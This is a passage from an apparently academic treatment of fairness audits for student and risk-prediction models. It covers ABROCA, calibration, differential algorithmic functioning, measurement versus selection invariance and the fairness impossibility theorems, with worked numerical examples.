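The program lets through 11 of the 12 students in the reference group who go on to answer correctly (0.92) and 7 of the 9 in the focal group (0.78). It also lets through 4 of the 8 students in the reference group who go on to answer wrongly (0.50) and 3 of the 11 in the focal group (0.27). The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps between the groups, 0.23. This measure flags a program that more often gives needless practice to capable students in one group, here 22 per cent of them in the focal group against 8 per cent in the reference group. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an audit tool for medical risk models, points out that the rate for positive cases depends only on the number of positive cases in the smaller group,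 and the figure of 0.78 here comes from nine students.

*Calibration by group* requires that predictions mean the same thing for everyone:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every prediction r and every group g

The example model meets this requirement exactly. In each group, 80 per cent of students with a prediction of 0.8 answer correctly, as do 60 per cent of those at 0.6 and 20 per cent of those at 0.2. With real data, the auditor sorts predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. This average is called the expected calibration error. It detects models that systematically underrate or overrate one group.

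*AUC by group* measures how well the model ranks right answers above wrong ones within each group. The reference group has 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Counting ties as half, the model ranks 73 of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.760. For the focal group, it ranks 77 of 99 pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.778.

*ABROCA* looks at the whole ROC curve, which shows the share of right answers above the cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cutoff:

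ABROCA = ∫ |ROC(reference) − ROC(focal)|, taken over false positive rates from 0 to 1

In the example, the focal curve is higher until the false positive rate reaches 0.40, and the reference curve is higher after that. The areas between them are 0.038 and 0.021. The AUC gap is the difference between these areas, 0.017, and ABROCA is their sum, 0.059. ABROCA therefore includes differences that favor one group at strict cutoffs and the other at lenient ones, which can cancel out in the AUC gap.

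Neither AUC by group nor ABROCA compares students from different groups. If the model lowered every focal student's prediction by 0.1, both would stay the same, although the focal group would have a calibration error of 0.1. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proposes xAUC, which does compare students across groups. In the example, a right answer from the reference group outranks a wrong one from the focal group 87 per cent of the time, but a right answer from the focal group outranks a wrong one from the reference group only 65 per cent of the time.

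Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) argue in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that a fair risk score should be about equally well calibrated, and rank cases about equally well, in all groups. A model can be well calibrated but rank poorly, or the reverse. If it gives every student their group's average success rate, it is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5 within each group. If it gives 0.51 to everyone who will succeed and 0.49 to everyone who won't, it ranks perfectly, but its predictions are far from the actual success rates of 1 and 0.

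Four of the five measures treat the recorded answer as the truth, so they can't detect a biased item that the model has learned to predict accurately.

### ABROCA is never zero in practice

An ABROCA of 0.059 from 40 students is not enough evidence to conclude that a model is biased. ABROCA adds up the absolute differences between two groups' ROC curves, so it can't be negative, and random variation in either curve tends to increase it. It also can't be smaller than the gap between the two AUCs.

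Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two equally large groups for which a classifier worked equally well, with an AUC of 0.8 in both, so the true ABROCA was zero. The median estimate was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. At 100 cases, about 97.5 per cent of the estimates lay above 0.03, so a researcher could easily conclude that a fair model was biased. The estimates rose further when one group made up 90 per cent of the cases or when 90 per cent of the outcomes were the same, and most of all when both were true. Educational data are often imbalanced in these ways, for instance when few students drop out and few belong to a minority.

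In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) found that ABROCA estimates follow no standard distribution, which rules out a textbook formula for significance. He proposes a permutation test:

1. Calculate ABROCA for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random and calculate it again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled results that exceed the real one.

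The permutation test must be adapted for knowledge tracing data because each student's many answers are not independent. In the Eedi test data, 1,702 students eligible for free school meals account for 252,602 predictions. Shuffling group labels answer by answer would treat these predictions as independent, and tiny differences would look significant. Dang and colleagues therefore shuffle labels between students, so that all of a student's answers get the same label. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

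They also report a bootstrap interval, which they calculate by repeatedly drawing students at random, with replacement, from each group and recalculating ABROCA. The interval helps to judge the size of a difference, but it can't show that the difference is real, because ABROCA is above zero in practically every sample. On data from the Open University, for instance, deep knowledge tracing had an ABROCA of 0.005 for students from deprived areas, with an interval of 0.005 to 0.018. That interval excludes zero, but the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.75. The interval works better for comparing two models on the same students, because the difference between two ABROCA values can be negative.

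Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. The main audit by Dang and colleagues has 44 tests, so at the 5 per cent level about two would be significant by chance even if every model were fair. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold the more tests there are.

The permutation test protects against false alarms but often misses real differences. In simulations with 1,000 test cases split evenly between two groups, Borchers found that the test reached the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 cases, which is more than most test sets in higher education contain. When groups or outcomes were split 90 to 10, even 2,000 cases weren't enough for a difference of 0.1. A non-significant result for a small group is therefore weak evidence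 that a model is fair to it.

Calibration error has a similar problem. Petersen and colleagues note that the standard estimates are biased in small samples, so a small group can look worse calibrated than a large one even when the model is equally well calibrated for both. They developed a less biased estimate.

### A lower AUC can come from the students, not the model

Another weakness of AUC, which a larger sample does not fix, is that it depends on how spread out the students' chances of success are as well as on the quality of the model. For example, a model might predict every student's exact chance of success. In one group, half of the students have a chance of 0.1 and half have 0.9. In the other group, half have 0.3 and half have 0.7. Half of the answers are right in each group, and the model is perfectly calibrated for both.

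In the first group, 90 per cent of right answers come from students with a chance of 0.9, and 90 per cent of wrong answers come from students with a chance of 0.1. The model therefore ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two tie with probability 0.18, and ties count half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The same calculation for the second group gives 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. The ROC curves don't cross, so ABROCA is 0.20, which would be highly significant in a permutation test with enough students. Yet no model could have a higher AUC for the second group, because the best possible prediction is a student's true chance.

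The effect is easy to see in a formula when the scores are roughly normal. *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (2021) writes each group's AUC in terms of the averages and variances of the scores among positive and negative cases. The AUC is the standard normal probability of

(average score of right answers − average score of wrong answers) / √(sum of the two variances)

If both variances are 1, a gap of 1 between the averages gives an AUC of 0.76, and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.64. The gap tends to be smaller for a group whose students are similar in ability or answer items of similar difficulty.

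Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Even the best possible model usually performs unequally across groups whose data are distributed differently, so equal performance is an unreliable standard of fairness. They suggest also comparing the groups after reweighting them to look alike. In the 40-student example, the auditor can count each focal student with a prediction of 0.8 twice and each one with a prediction of 0.2 as half. The weighted focal group then has 8, 3 and 1 right answers and 2, 2 and 4 wrong ones, the same as the reference group. Both AUCs are 0.760 and ABROCA is zero, so the original difference came entirely from how many students had each prediction.

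Reweighting by prediction only works where the groups' predictions overlap, which they don't in the example with 0.1 and 0.9. It also doesn't show why one group's predictions are bunched together. The students' chances may really be similar, or the model may have too little information to tell the students apart, perhaps because their answer records are short. Such a lack of information is a real disadvantage for the group, and it can occur even when the model is perfectly calibrated. One can check for it by giving the model more information about the group. If the group's predictions spread out and remain calibrated, they were bunched partly because the model lacked information.

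Medical researchers face the same question. In *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026) searched for kinds of patients for whom a widely used heart-disease model has a low AUC. They conclude that a low AUC can reflect the patients in the validation sample as well as a weakness of the model. Their remedies include refitting the model and giving less weight to patients whose predicted risks hardly vary.

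### What counts as a biased measurement?

None of the measures so far compares students who are equal in the skill that should matter. Tay, Woo and colleagues, psychologists who use machine learning to assess people, base their definition of bias on that comparison. In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, they say that a trained model has *machine learning measurement bias* if it functions differently between subgroups. The empirical signs are that the model gives different scores to groups with the same true level of the trait, or that it predicts less accurately for one of the groups.

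Measurement bias is distinct from fairness, which is a broader social idea. A model has no measurement bias if the difference between groups in its scores is real, even if using those scores to select people would be unfair. This matches the psychometric distinction between differential item functioning (DIF) and a real difference in ability.

Bias can enter through the data or through training. The data can introduce bias if groups differ in how well the recorded "ground truth" represents the trait, how the trait appears on the platform, what behaviour expresses it, or what features a computer extracts from that behaviour. Behaviour differs, for example, when two groups of equal skill ask for help at different rates, which can bias a student model that uses help requests. Training adds bias if the algorithm uses or weights the features differently for the groups.

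A gap in accuracy between groups can be misleading when accuracy is measured by AUC, because even a perfect model will have a lower AUC for a group whose students have similar chances of success. Whether the model scores one group too high or too low is closer to what a school wants to know, but an auditor can check this only with a measure of the students' true level.

### Differential algorithmic functioning

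Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, apply the idea of DIF to decisions. They need three pieces of information: the algorithm's decision D, the protected group G, and a justified attribute W, meaning something that ought to influence the decision. An algorithm shows *differential algorithmic functioning* (DAF) if

P(D = 1 | W, G = focal) ≠ P(D = 1 | W, G = reference)

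Under DAF, students from different groups with the same W have unequal chances of a given decision. Having no DAF is the same as *conditional statistical parity*, an older fairness criterion, but Suk and Han also describe the pattern of the difference. As with DIF, DAF is *uniform* if the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every level of W and *non-uniform* if the ratio changes.

Suk and Han adapt three DIF tests. For the Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression, they replace the total score with W and the answer with the decision. The residual test relies on an item response model, which doesn't apply here because a decision isn't an answer to an item. Suk and Han instead predict the decision from W alone with an ensemble of machine-learning models, then compare the groups' average residuals and average squared residuals.

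In simulations with 1,000 people per group and an effect of 0.4 in log odds, the tests detected DAF at these rates:

| Test | No DAF | Uniform DAF | Non-uniform DAF that cancels out overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Mantel-Haenszel | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression, group and product terms | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Residuals, combined | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

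An algorithm can satisfy statistical parity while treating equally qualified people differently at almost every level of qualification. The Mantel-Haenszel test also misses this pattern, as it does when used to detect DIF.

Their example is an algorithm that recommends which children should repeat kindergarten. The data cover 11,532 children from an American study that began following kindergarteners in the autumn of 1998. A random forest used 60 variables, including gender, race, ethnicity, poverty, teachers' ratings and facts about the home, to predict whether each child was actually held back. The algorithm recommended repeating the year if the prediction passed a cutoff, and the researchers tried cutoffs from 0.25 to 0.50. As W, they used a single factor score summarising six test results in reading, mathematics and general knowledge.

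Statistical parity failed at every cutoff for all four protected variables, while differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) depended on the cutoff. At cutoffs up to 0.40, the logistic regression and residual tests found non-uniform DAF by gender, race and ethnicity. For poverty, only the residual test found DAF, at cutoffs below 0.40. The tests found none above 0.40, and Suk and Han conclude that a cutoff above 0.40 can eliminate DAF.

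That conclusion is too strong. Few children repeat kindergarten, and a higher cutoff selects even fewer, so we can't determine from the p-values alone whether the differences disappeared or there were too few selected children to detect them. The odds ratios with their intervals would be more informative. Passing a test also doesn't justify a cutoff that leaves out children who would benefit from another year.

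The choice of W also affects the result. Suk and Han chose test scores because they think the decision should rest on general achievement. Someone who also considers maturity relevant would include the teachers' ratings of behaviour and might get a different result. Researchers have to justify their choice of W from knowledge of the subject. Suk and Han add that an algorithm with DAF is only potentially unfair, just as an item with DIF may be fair because it measures something relevant.

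### Disadvantages that arise in combination

An algorithm may be fair to girls on average and to older students on average, but not to older girls. Suk and Han (2024), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning*, call DAF *interactive* if, among students with the same W, the effect of one protected variable depends on another. They test for it by adding products of the protected variables to the logistic regression, or by using a penalised regression that shrinks unneeded effects to zero.

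Their clearest example is an algorithm that recommends Colombian students for cash payments linked to schooling. W is the government's poverty index, on which a lower value means a poorer household. The algorithm recommended 59 per cent of girls who were older than usual for their grade, 74 per cent of other girls, and 75 per cent of boys in both age groups. Without the split by age, the gap looks small, at 71 per cent for girls and 75 per cent for boys. Among the poorest students, all four groups had similar chances of being recommended, but as the index rose, the chance fell quickly for older girls and hardly changed for the others. The DAF is therefore both non-uniform and interactive.

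Interactions are hard to detect because the groups are smaller. In the simulations, the logistic test detected an interactive effect 80 per cent of the time with 500 people in each of four groups, and 98 per cent of the time with 1,000. The penalised regression detected it only 44 to 48 per cent of the time with 500. A new analysis of the kindergarten data included about 3,500 White children of each gender but fewer than 700 Black children of each gender. Logistic regression detected no interaction of race and gender at any cutoff, whereas the penalised regression detected one at some cutoffs.

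### When the justified attribute is an estimated ability

Ability is the natural choice of W for a student model, but an auditor has to estimate it, which changes what the auditor can conclude from a DAF test.

If the auditor uses the algorithm's own ability estimate as W, the audit can never detect DAF. When the program lets students move on if their estimated ability exceeds 0.5, for example, students with the same estimate always get the same decision. The algorithm would pass the audit even if biased items had lowered the focal group's estimates. W therefore has to come from other evidence, such as a separate test.

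A separate test brings its own error, and matching on a noisy score creates differences that don't exist. Take a reference group with an average ability of 0.5 and a focal group with an average of −0.5, each with a variance of 1. A student with a high estimate may be able or may have been lucky. In the weaker group fewer students are able, so luck explains more of the high estimates. For an estimate e, the expected true ability is approximately

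reliability × e + (1 − reliability) × group average

where the reliability is 1 / (1 + 1/information). This is the same weighted average that pulls an ability estimate toward a prior. With equal estimates, the reference student's expected ability is higher by (1 − reliability) times the gap between the group averages.

A hypothetical fair program uses each student's true ability θ and lets the student move on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), regardless of group. The table shows what an auditor would see among students with an estimated ability of 0.

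| Information in the auditor's test | Reliability | Ability gap at equal estimates | Reference students who move on | Focal students who move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (three items) | 0.37 | 0.63 | 57% | 43% |
| 5 (at least 20 items) | 0.83 | 0.17 | 52% | 48% |
| 11 (at least 44 items) | 0.92 | 0.08 | 51% | 49% |

With three items, the false DAF is almost as large as the 0.6 penalty on the biased item in the earlier DIF examples. Even the false DAF in the middle row would usually be statistically significant with 5,000 students in each group. Adding students makes a significant false result more likely, and only a more precise test reduces the false DAF.

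Under the Rasch model, DIF analysts avoid this problem if they match students on a total score that includes the item they are testing. A DAF analysis lacks this protection because an algorithm's decision isn't an item in the test.

Pulling every student's estimate toward the same average doesn't help either. If the test is equally precise for everyone, this only rescales the estimates, and the auditor matches the same students as before. Pulling each estimate toward the student's own group average does help, because students with the same adjusted estimate then have the same expected ability. A group-specific prior is hard to defend for scoring individuals, but here it only determines which students are compared. Shealy and Stout's simultaneous item bias test, a DIF method from 1993, makes a related correction, and Suk and Han mention it as a candidate for future DAF work.

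The correction relies on group averages from fair items. If every item in the auditor's test is 0.6 harder for focal students, their ability estimates are 0.6 too low, and a focal student matched with a reference student is really 0.6 more able. A fair program would then seem to favour the focal group, and a program that underrated focal students by 0.6 would seem fair.

Noisy matching may affect the kindergarten study. Its factor score summarises six test results, so it is far more reliable than a three-item test, but the random forest also used teachers' ratings of the children's reading and mathematics, which may contain information about achievement that the tests missed. If so, children from a group with lower average achievement would be recommended to repeat the year more often than other children with the same factor score, even if the algorithm did not use the group label. That could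 explain part of the DAF by race and ethnicity. Suk and Han warn in their later paper that a W with substantial measurement error can mislead, but they leave the size of the effect to future research.

### Predictive models as test takers

Xu, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Evaluation with Item Response Theory*, use item response theory in a different way. In their framework, Fair-IRT, the predictive models are the test takers and the people they make predictions about are the items. A model's "answer" for a person is a *situation test score*:

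score = 1 − |predicted probability − predicted probability with the protected attribute flipped|

If a model gives a woman a 0.30 chance of a high income and would give an otherwise identical man 0.45, the score is 0.85. Such scores lie between 0 and 1 instead of being right or wrong, so Xu and colleagues use a variant called beta item response theory. Each model has an ability θ to predict fairly, and each person has a difficulty δ and a discrimination a. Abilities and difficulties lie between 0 and 1. The expected score is

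1 / (1 + (δ / (1 − δ))^a × (θ / (1 − θ))^(−a))

This is equivalent to the two-parameter model, because the expected score can be written as σ(a × (log odds of θ − log odds of δ)). A person whose difficulty δ is near 1 gets an unfair prediction from almost every model. If a person's discrimination a is negative, the generally fairer models give that person less fair predictions than other models do.

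Xu and colleagues tried the method on 24 models that predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Sex was the protected attribute, and 1,000 people served as items. The most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.929, had a fairness ability of 0.88. The two fairest had abilities of 0.95 and 0.94, with AUCs of 0.900 and 0.920, so choosing a fairer model would have reduced accuracy only slightly. The four linear models had abilities between 0.44 and 0.48, but one of them had an AUC of 0.913, so accuracy alone would not have identified them as less fair.

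With all discriminations set to 1, the log odds of an unfair score are the sum of a term for the person and a term for the model. For one person in the census data, the person's term was 1.24. A linear model's term was −0.05, which gives an expected fairness score of 0.23, and the fairest model's was −2.92, which gives 0.84. A second test used 15 models that predict the first-year grades of American law students, with gender as the protected attribute. One student got fair predictions from all 15, regardless of how fair each model was overall.

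A person's high difficulty shows only that predictions from most of the models tested depend strongly on sex for people like them, perhaps because the models all learned from the same data. Xu and colleagues describe difficulty as unfairness that originates in the individual, which is misleading because a person can't cause a model's predictions to depend on their sex.

Fair-IRT has other limits as an audit tool. It handles only one protected attribute and one fairness measure at a time. It can't assess a single model, because it needs a set of models that differ clearly in fairness, and a model's ability has meaning only relative to the others in the set. The two parameters for each person come from only 24 scores, so they are imprecise. Xu and colleagues also count a prediction as fair if the score is above 0.5, so changing a person's sex could move the predicted probability by 49 percentage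 points without counting as unfair. They chose this threshold for simplicity, and an auditor would need a stricter one.

The situation test score is a poor fit for most student models. NeuralCDM, Deep-IRT and AKT don't take gender or income as an input, so there is no attribute to flip. Each model would get a perfect score even if it had learned a group's disadvantage from that group's answers to biased items.

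## Can a model treat equal ability equally and still make unequal errors?

Suppose a test gives equally able students the same chance of passing, whatever their group. It passes 60 per cent of qualified students just above the bar and 90 per cent of those well above it. It also wrongly passes 40 per cent of students just below the bar and 10 per cent of those well below it. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 students that differ only in how many students they have at each level:

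| Level | Chance of passing | Reference students | Of whom pass | Focal students | Of whom pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the bar | 0.9 | 420 | 378 | 120 | 108 |
| Just above | 0.6 | 180 | 108 | 280 | 168 |
| Just below | 0.4 | 280 | 112 | 180 | 72 |
| Well below | 0.1 | 120 | 12 | 420 | 42 |

Among qualified students, 70 per cent of the reference group and 30 per cent of the focal group are well above the bar. *Sensitivity*, the share of qualified students who pass, is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 in the reference group and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 in the focal group. *Specificity*, the share of unqualified students who fail, is 0.69 in the reference group and 0.81 in the focal group. The *positive predictive value*, the share of passing students who are qualified, is 0.80 and 0.71 respectively. The *negative predictive value*, the share of failing students who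 are unqualified, is 0.71 and 0.80.

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, proved that this conflict is general. They call a test *selection invariant* if all four rates are the same in both groups, and show that a measurement-invariant test is normally not selection invariant when the groups differ in ability.

### Why the rates differ

The basic version of the proof makes four assumptions:

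- Ability is normally distributed in each group, with different averages but the same variance.
- The test score rises in a straight line with ability, apart from normally distributed error that is equally large at every ability.
- The line and the size of the error are the same in both groups, which is measurement invariance.
- One cut-off on ability separates qualified from unqualified students, and one cut-off on the score decides who passes.

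A count of right answers never fits the straight line exactly, because it can't go below zero or above the number of items. Borsboom and colleagues expect a close fit if the test is reasonably long and its items' difficulties are well spread.

Under these assumptions, sensitivity and positive predictive value are higher in the group with the higher average, and specificity and negative predictive value are higher in the other group. To see why, imagine slowly raising a group's average ability, μ, while its variance, σ², stays the same. The share of students who are qualified then grows at the relative rate

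(average ability of qualified students − μ) / σ²

The share who are qualified and also pass grows at the relative rate

(average ability of qualified students who pass − μ) / σ²

As a group's average ability rises, the share of its students who are qualified and pass grows proportionally faster than the share who are qualified, because qualified students who pass are more able on average than qualified students as a whole. Sensitivity is the first share divided by the second, so it rises too. The positive predictive value also rises, because qualified students who pass are more able on average than all students who pass. By the same reasoning, specificity and the negative predictive value fall.

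Borsboom and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup disappears in the total. In their example, a police department hires 80 per cent of applicants and a fire department 30 per cent, regardless of sex. If 40 women and 10 men apply to the police, and 10 women and 40 men apply to the fire department, 35 women and 20 men get jobs. Here, levels of ability correspond to the departments.

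### How large the difference is

Borsboom and colleagues simulated two equally large groups whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart. They selected the top 5 or 25 per cent of the combined group and varied the test's reliability from 1.00 down to 0.70. Sensitivity differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. As reliability fell, the difference in positive predictive value grew quickly, to as much as 20 points. Differences in specificity and negative predictive value were smaller and became serious only when the test selected more people.

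The same pattern appears in a calculation for a reference group with an average ability of 0.5 and a focal group with an average of −0.5, each with a variance of 1. Students are qualified if their ability is above 0 and pass if their estimated ability is above 0. The calculation assumes that the estimate's error is normally distributed with the same variance for everyone.

| Information in the test | Sensitivity, reference | Sensitivity, focal | Positive predictive value, reference | Positive predictive value, focal |
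|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (three items) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 5 (at least 20 items) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 11 (at least 44 items) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

### When one group is more spread out

Groups can also differ in variance. For this case, Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, found that the original paper had reversed one of its inequalities for specificity and negative predictive value. They also showed that the direction of the inequality depends on how far each group's average lies from the cut-off, measured in that group's standard deviations. The original paper had set the cut-off at zero, which hid the cut-off's effect.

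The corrected result means that two groups can have unequal error rates even if the same share of each is qualified. For example, if two groups both have an average ability at the cut-off, half of each is qualified. If their standard deviations are 1 and 1.5 and the test has information 5, all four rates are 0.87 in the narrower group and 0.91 in the wider one. The rates are higher in the wider group because a smaller share of its students is near the cut-off, where most errors happen.

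Heesen and Romeijn also dropped most of the assumptions. Their result covers any procedure for accepting or rejecting people, provided that the chance of acceptance rises with ability and is the same for equally able people in both groups. It therefore doesn't matter whether the decision is based on a sum score, a Rasch estimate or a neural network. The two groups' ability distributions must have the same basic shape, which can be normal, uniform, exponential or any other from a broad family. Sensitivity can be equal in one special case, when the upper tail is exponential, because qualified students in both groups then have the same distribution of ability above the cut-off.

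### Equal measurement or equal prediction

A school might instead want a test score to predict a later outcome, such as a grade, with the same regression line in every group. This property, called *predictive invariance*, is an older definition of an unbiased test. Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that it also conflicts with measurement invariance when groups differ in ability, except in unusual cases.

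The reason is again that students with equal estimates differ in average ability if their groups do. For the two groups above and a test with information 5, the difference is 0.17. If each unit of ability adds half a grade point in both groups, focal students will get grades about 0.08 points lower than reference students with the same score. The common line then *overpredicts* the focal group's grades, although the test measures both groups in the same way.

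Making every item 0.2 harder for focal students would remove the overprediction, because their scores would drop just enough that equal scores meant equal expected ability. Borsboom and colleagues argue from results like this that measurement invariance is the better definition of an unbiased test, since a test can achieve predictive invariance by penalising the weaker group. They add that a researcher who uses predictive invariance must choose an outcome and a date for measuring it, and both choices affect the result.

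Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, tested both kinds of invariance on the same data from students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. They assumed that one general ability underlies the reading, writing and mathematics parts of the SAT admission test. On average, Black students scored 0.35 standard deviations lower in mathematics than White students with the same general ability, and Hispanic students scored 0.19 lower. The differences in writing were close to zero.

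Black students' first-year grades were 0.19 points lower than those of White students with the same observed scores. Allowing for measurement error reduced the average gap only to 0.17, although about a quarter of the statistically significant gaps stopped being significant. Measurement error therefore seems to explain little of the overprediction. The mathematics penalty can't easily explain it either, because a test that understates Black students' ability should make their grades higher than predicted.

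Culpepper and colleagues' estimate of the penalty depends on their assumption that the reading test, their anchor, works alike in all groups. Two of the three tests are also verbal, so the general ability they estimated may lie closer to verbal skill, and some of the 0.35 penalty may be a real difference in mathematics.

### The machine-learning theorems

Machine-learning researchers faced a related conflict in 2016, in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups.

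Both were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with one equation. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk and FNR the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. Then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a positive prediction is equally likely to be correct in two groups but the groups have different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal. In Chouldechova's recidivism data, 51 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending were 1.04 and 0.64. For positive predictions to be equally reliable in both groups, the ratio of the false positive rate to sensitivity had to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

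Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a model that predicts probabilities can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal success rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average prediction for positive cases in both groups, and the same average prediction for negative cases in both groups.

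A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average prediction for right answers, x the average for wrong ones and p the group's share of right answers. Calibration makes the average prediction equal to p, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If a calibrated model has the same average prediction for right answers in both groups, and the same average prediction for wrong answers, the groups must have the same success rate unless the model predicts every answer perfectly. In the previous section's example of 40 students, the success rate was 0.60 in the reference group and 0.45 in the focal group. The calibrated model's average prediction for right answers was 0.70 in the reference group and 0.60 in the focal group, and for wrong answers it was 0.45 and 0.33.

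How much this matters depends on the size of the gap between the groups' success rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can meet the conditions approximately only if the success rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) stresses that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria if those criteria are relaxed slightly. The two results are compatible. Suppose the success rates are 0.60 and 0.53, a gap as large as the one between pupils on the Eedi platform who were eligible for free school meals and those who weren't. If a calibrated model's predictions have a variance of 0.06 in both groups, the groups' average predictions differ by about 0.06 for right answers and 0.05 for wrong ones. A school that tolerates differences of 0.1 would see no conflict between the conditions.

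These theorems follow from Bayes' theorem and don't involve ability. If success rates differ, designers can equalise the error rates and accept unequal predictive values, or the reverse. Heesen and Romeijn explain that measurement invariance, which does involve ability, is a stronger requirement. When success rates differ but ability is equally spread out in each group, it makes both the error rates and the predictive values unequal. Equal success rates don't always prevent this, as the two groups with different standard deviations showed.

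Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. They treat a criterion as a function of the data whose average should be the same in both groups. If the groups' data differ at all, some function has different averages, even if every function on the checklist passes. However, their definition allows any function, including the number of exercises a student attempted, so the difference may be one that nobody would call unfair. The theorem doesn't help an auditor decide which differences matter.

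### Can anything be done?

In the example with information 5, lowering the focal group's cut-off from 0 to −0.19 while keeping the reference group's at 0 raises the focal group's sensitivity to 0.90, the same as the reference group's. The specificities also become nearly equal, at 0.83 for the reference group and 0.84 for the focal group. But a focal student whose ability is 0 now passes 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an equally able reference student. The focal group's positive predictive value also falls from 0.79 to 0.72.

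Making the estimate of each student's ability as accurate as possible would move the cut-offs the other way. With group-specific priors, a focal student would need an estimate of 0.1 to have an expected ability of 0, and a reference student would need only −0.1.

Borsboom and colleagues note that separate cut-offs are widely seen as unfair and may be illegal. They quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who would use group information when a test serves as a measurement, as in a medical diagnosis, but not when it serves as a contest, as in college admission. Assigning extra practice is closer to a diagnosis. Chouldechova is more open to separate cut-offs, because the alternatives can have worse consequences. Matching White defendants' false positive rate while keeping predictive values equal would have meant missing about 70 per cent of Black defendants who reoffended.

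Longer tests give more reliable scores, which helps everyone, but they narrow the sensitivity gap slowly. The gap was 0.08 with three items and 0.06 with at least 44, and it would still be about 0.02 with at least 400 Rasch items. Giving a longer test only to the lower-scoring group would narrow the sensitivity gap but widen the specificity gap.

Borsboom and colleagues propose giving any student who scores close to the cut-off extra items with difficulties near it. This adds precision where most errors happen and treats both groups alike. The method should suit a tutoring program, which can easily ask another question before deciding. They had not tested how many extra items it would take.

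An auditor can report each group's pass rates by ability level, here 60 and 90 per cent, instead of the overall rates of 81 per cent for one group and 69 per cent for the other. If equally able students have equal chances, the gap between the groups disappears at each level. The levels must be narrow, since a broad band such as "qualified" brings the gap back, and they must come from a precise test with sound anchors.

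A gap in errors can remain even when an auditor compares similar people. In Chouldechova's data, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black as for White defendants. They were still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the severity of the charge. Differences in risk that these variables miss could explain part of the remaining gap.

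### What an unequal error rate says about a student model

Audits of student models usually define errors by the recorded answer rather than by whether a student's true ability is above a bar, but the same mechanism applies. Suppose that students have an ability of either 1 or −1 and answer an item of difficulty 0, so their chances of answering correctly under the Rasch model are 0.73 and 0.27. A program lets 80 per cent of the higher-ability students and 20 per cent of the lower-ability students move on, whatever their group. The higher-ability students make up 70 per cent of the reference group and 30 per cent of the focal group.

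| | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| Students who would answer correctly and move on | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Students who would answer wrongly and move on | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The equalized odds difference is 0.20, although the item has no DIF and the program treats equally able students alike. An auditor who found this gap in NeuralCDM or AKT could not conclude that the network had learned a bias against the focal group. Removing group information would not close the gap either, because the program in the example never had any.

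The gap still matters to the students. Nearly half of the focal students who would have answered correctly get practice they may not need, compared with 28 per cent of the reference students. A school may find this unacceptable whatever its cause. If so, a better-targeted test is a more promising remedy than retraining the model to equalise the rates, because retraining would give students of equal ability different chances of moving on.

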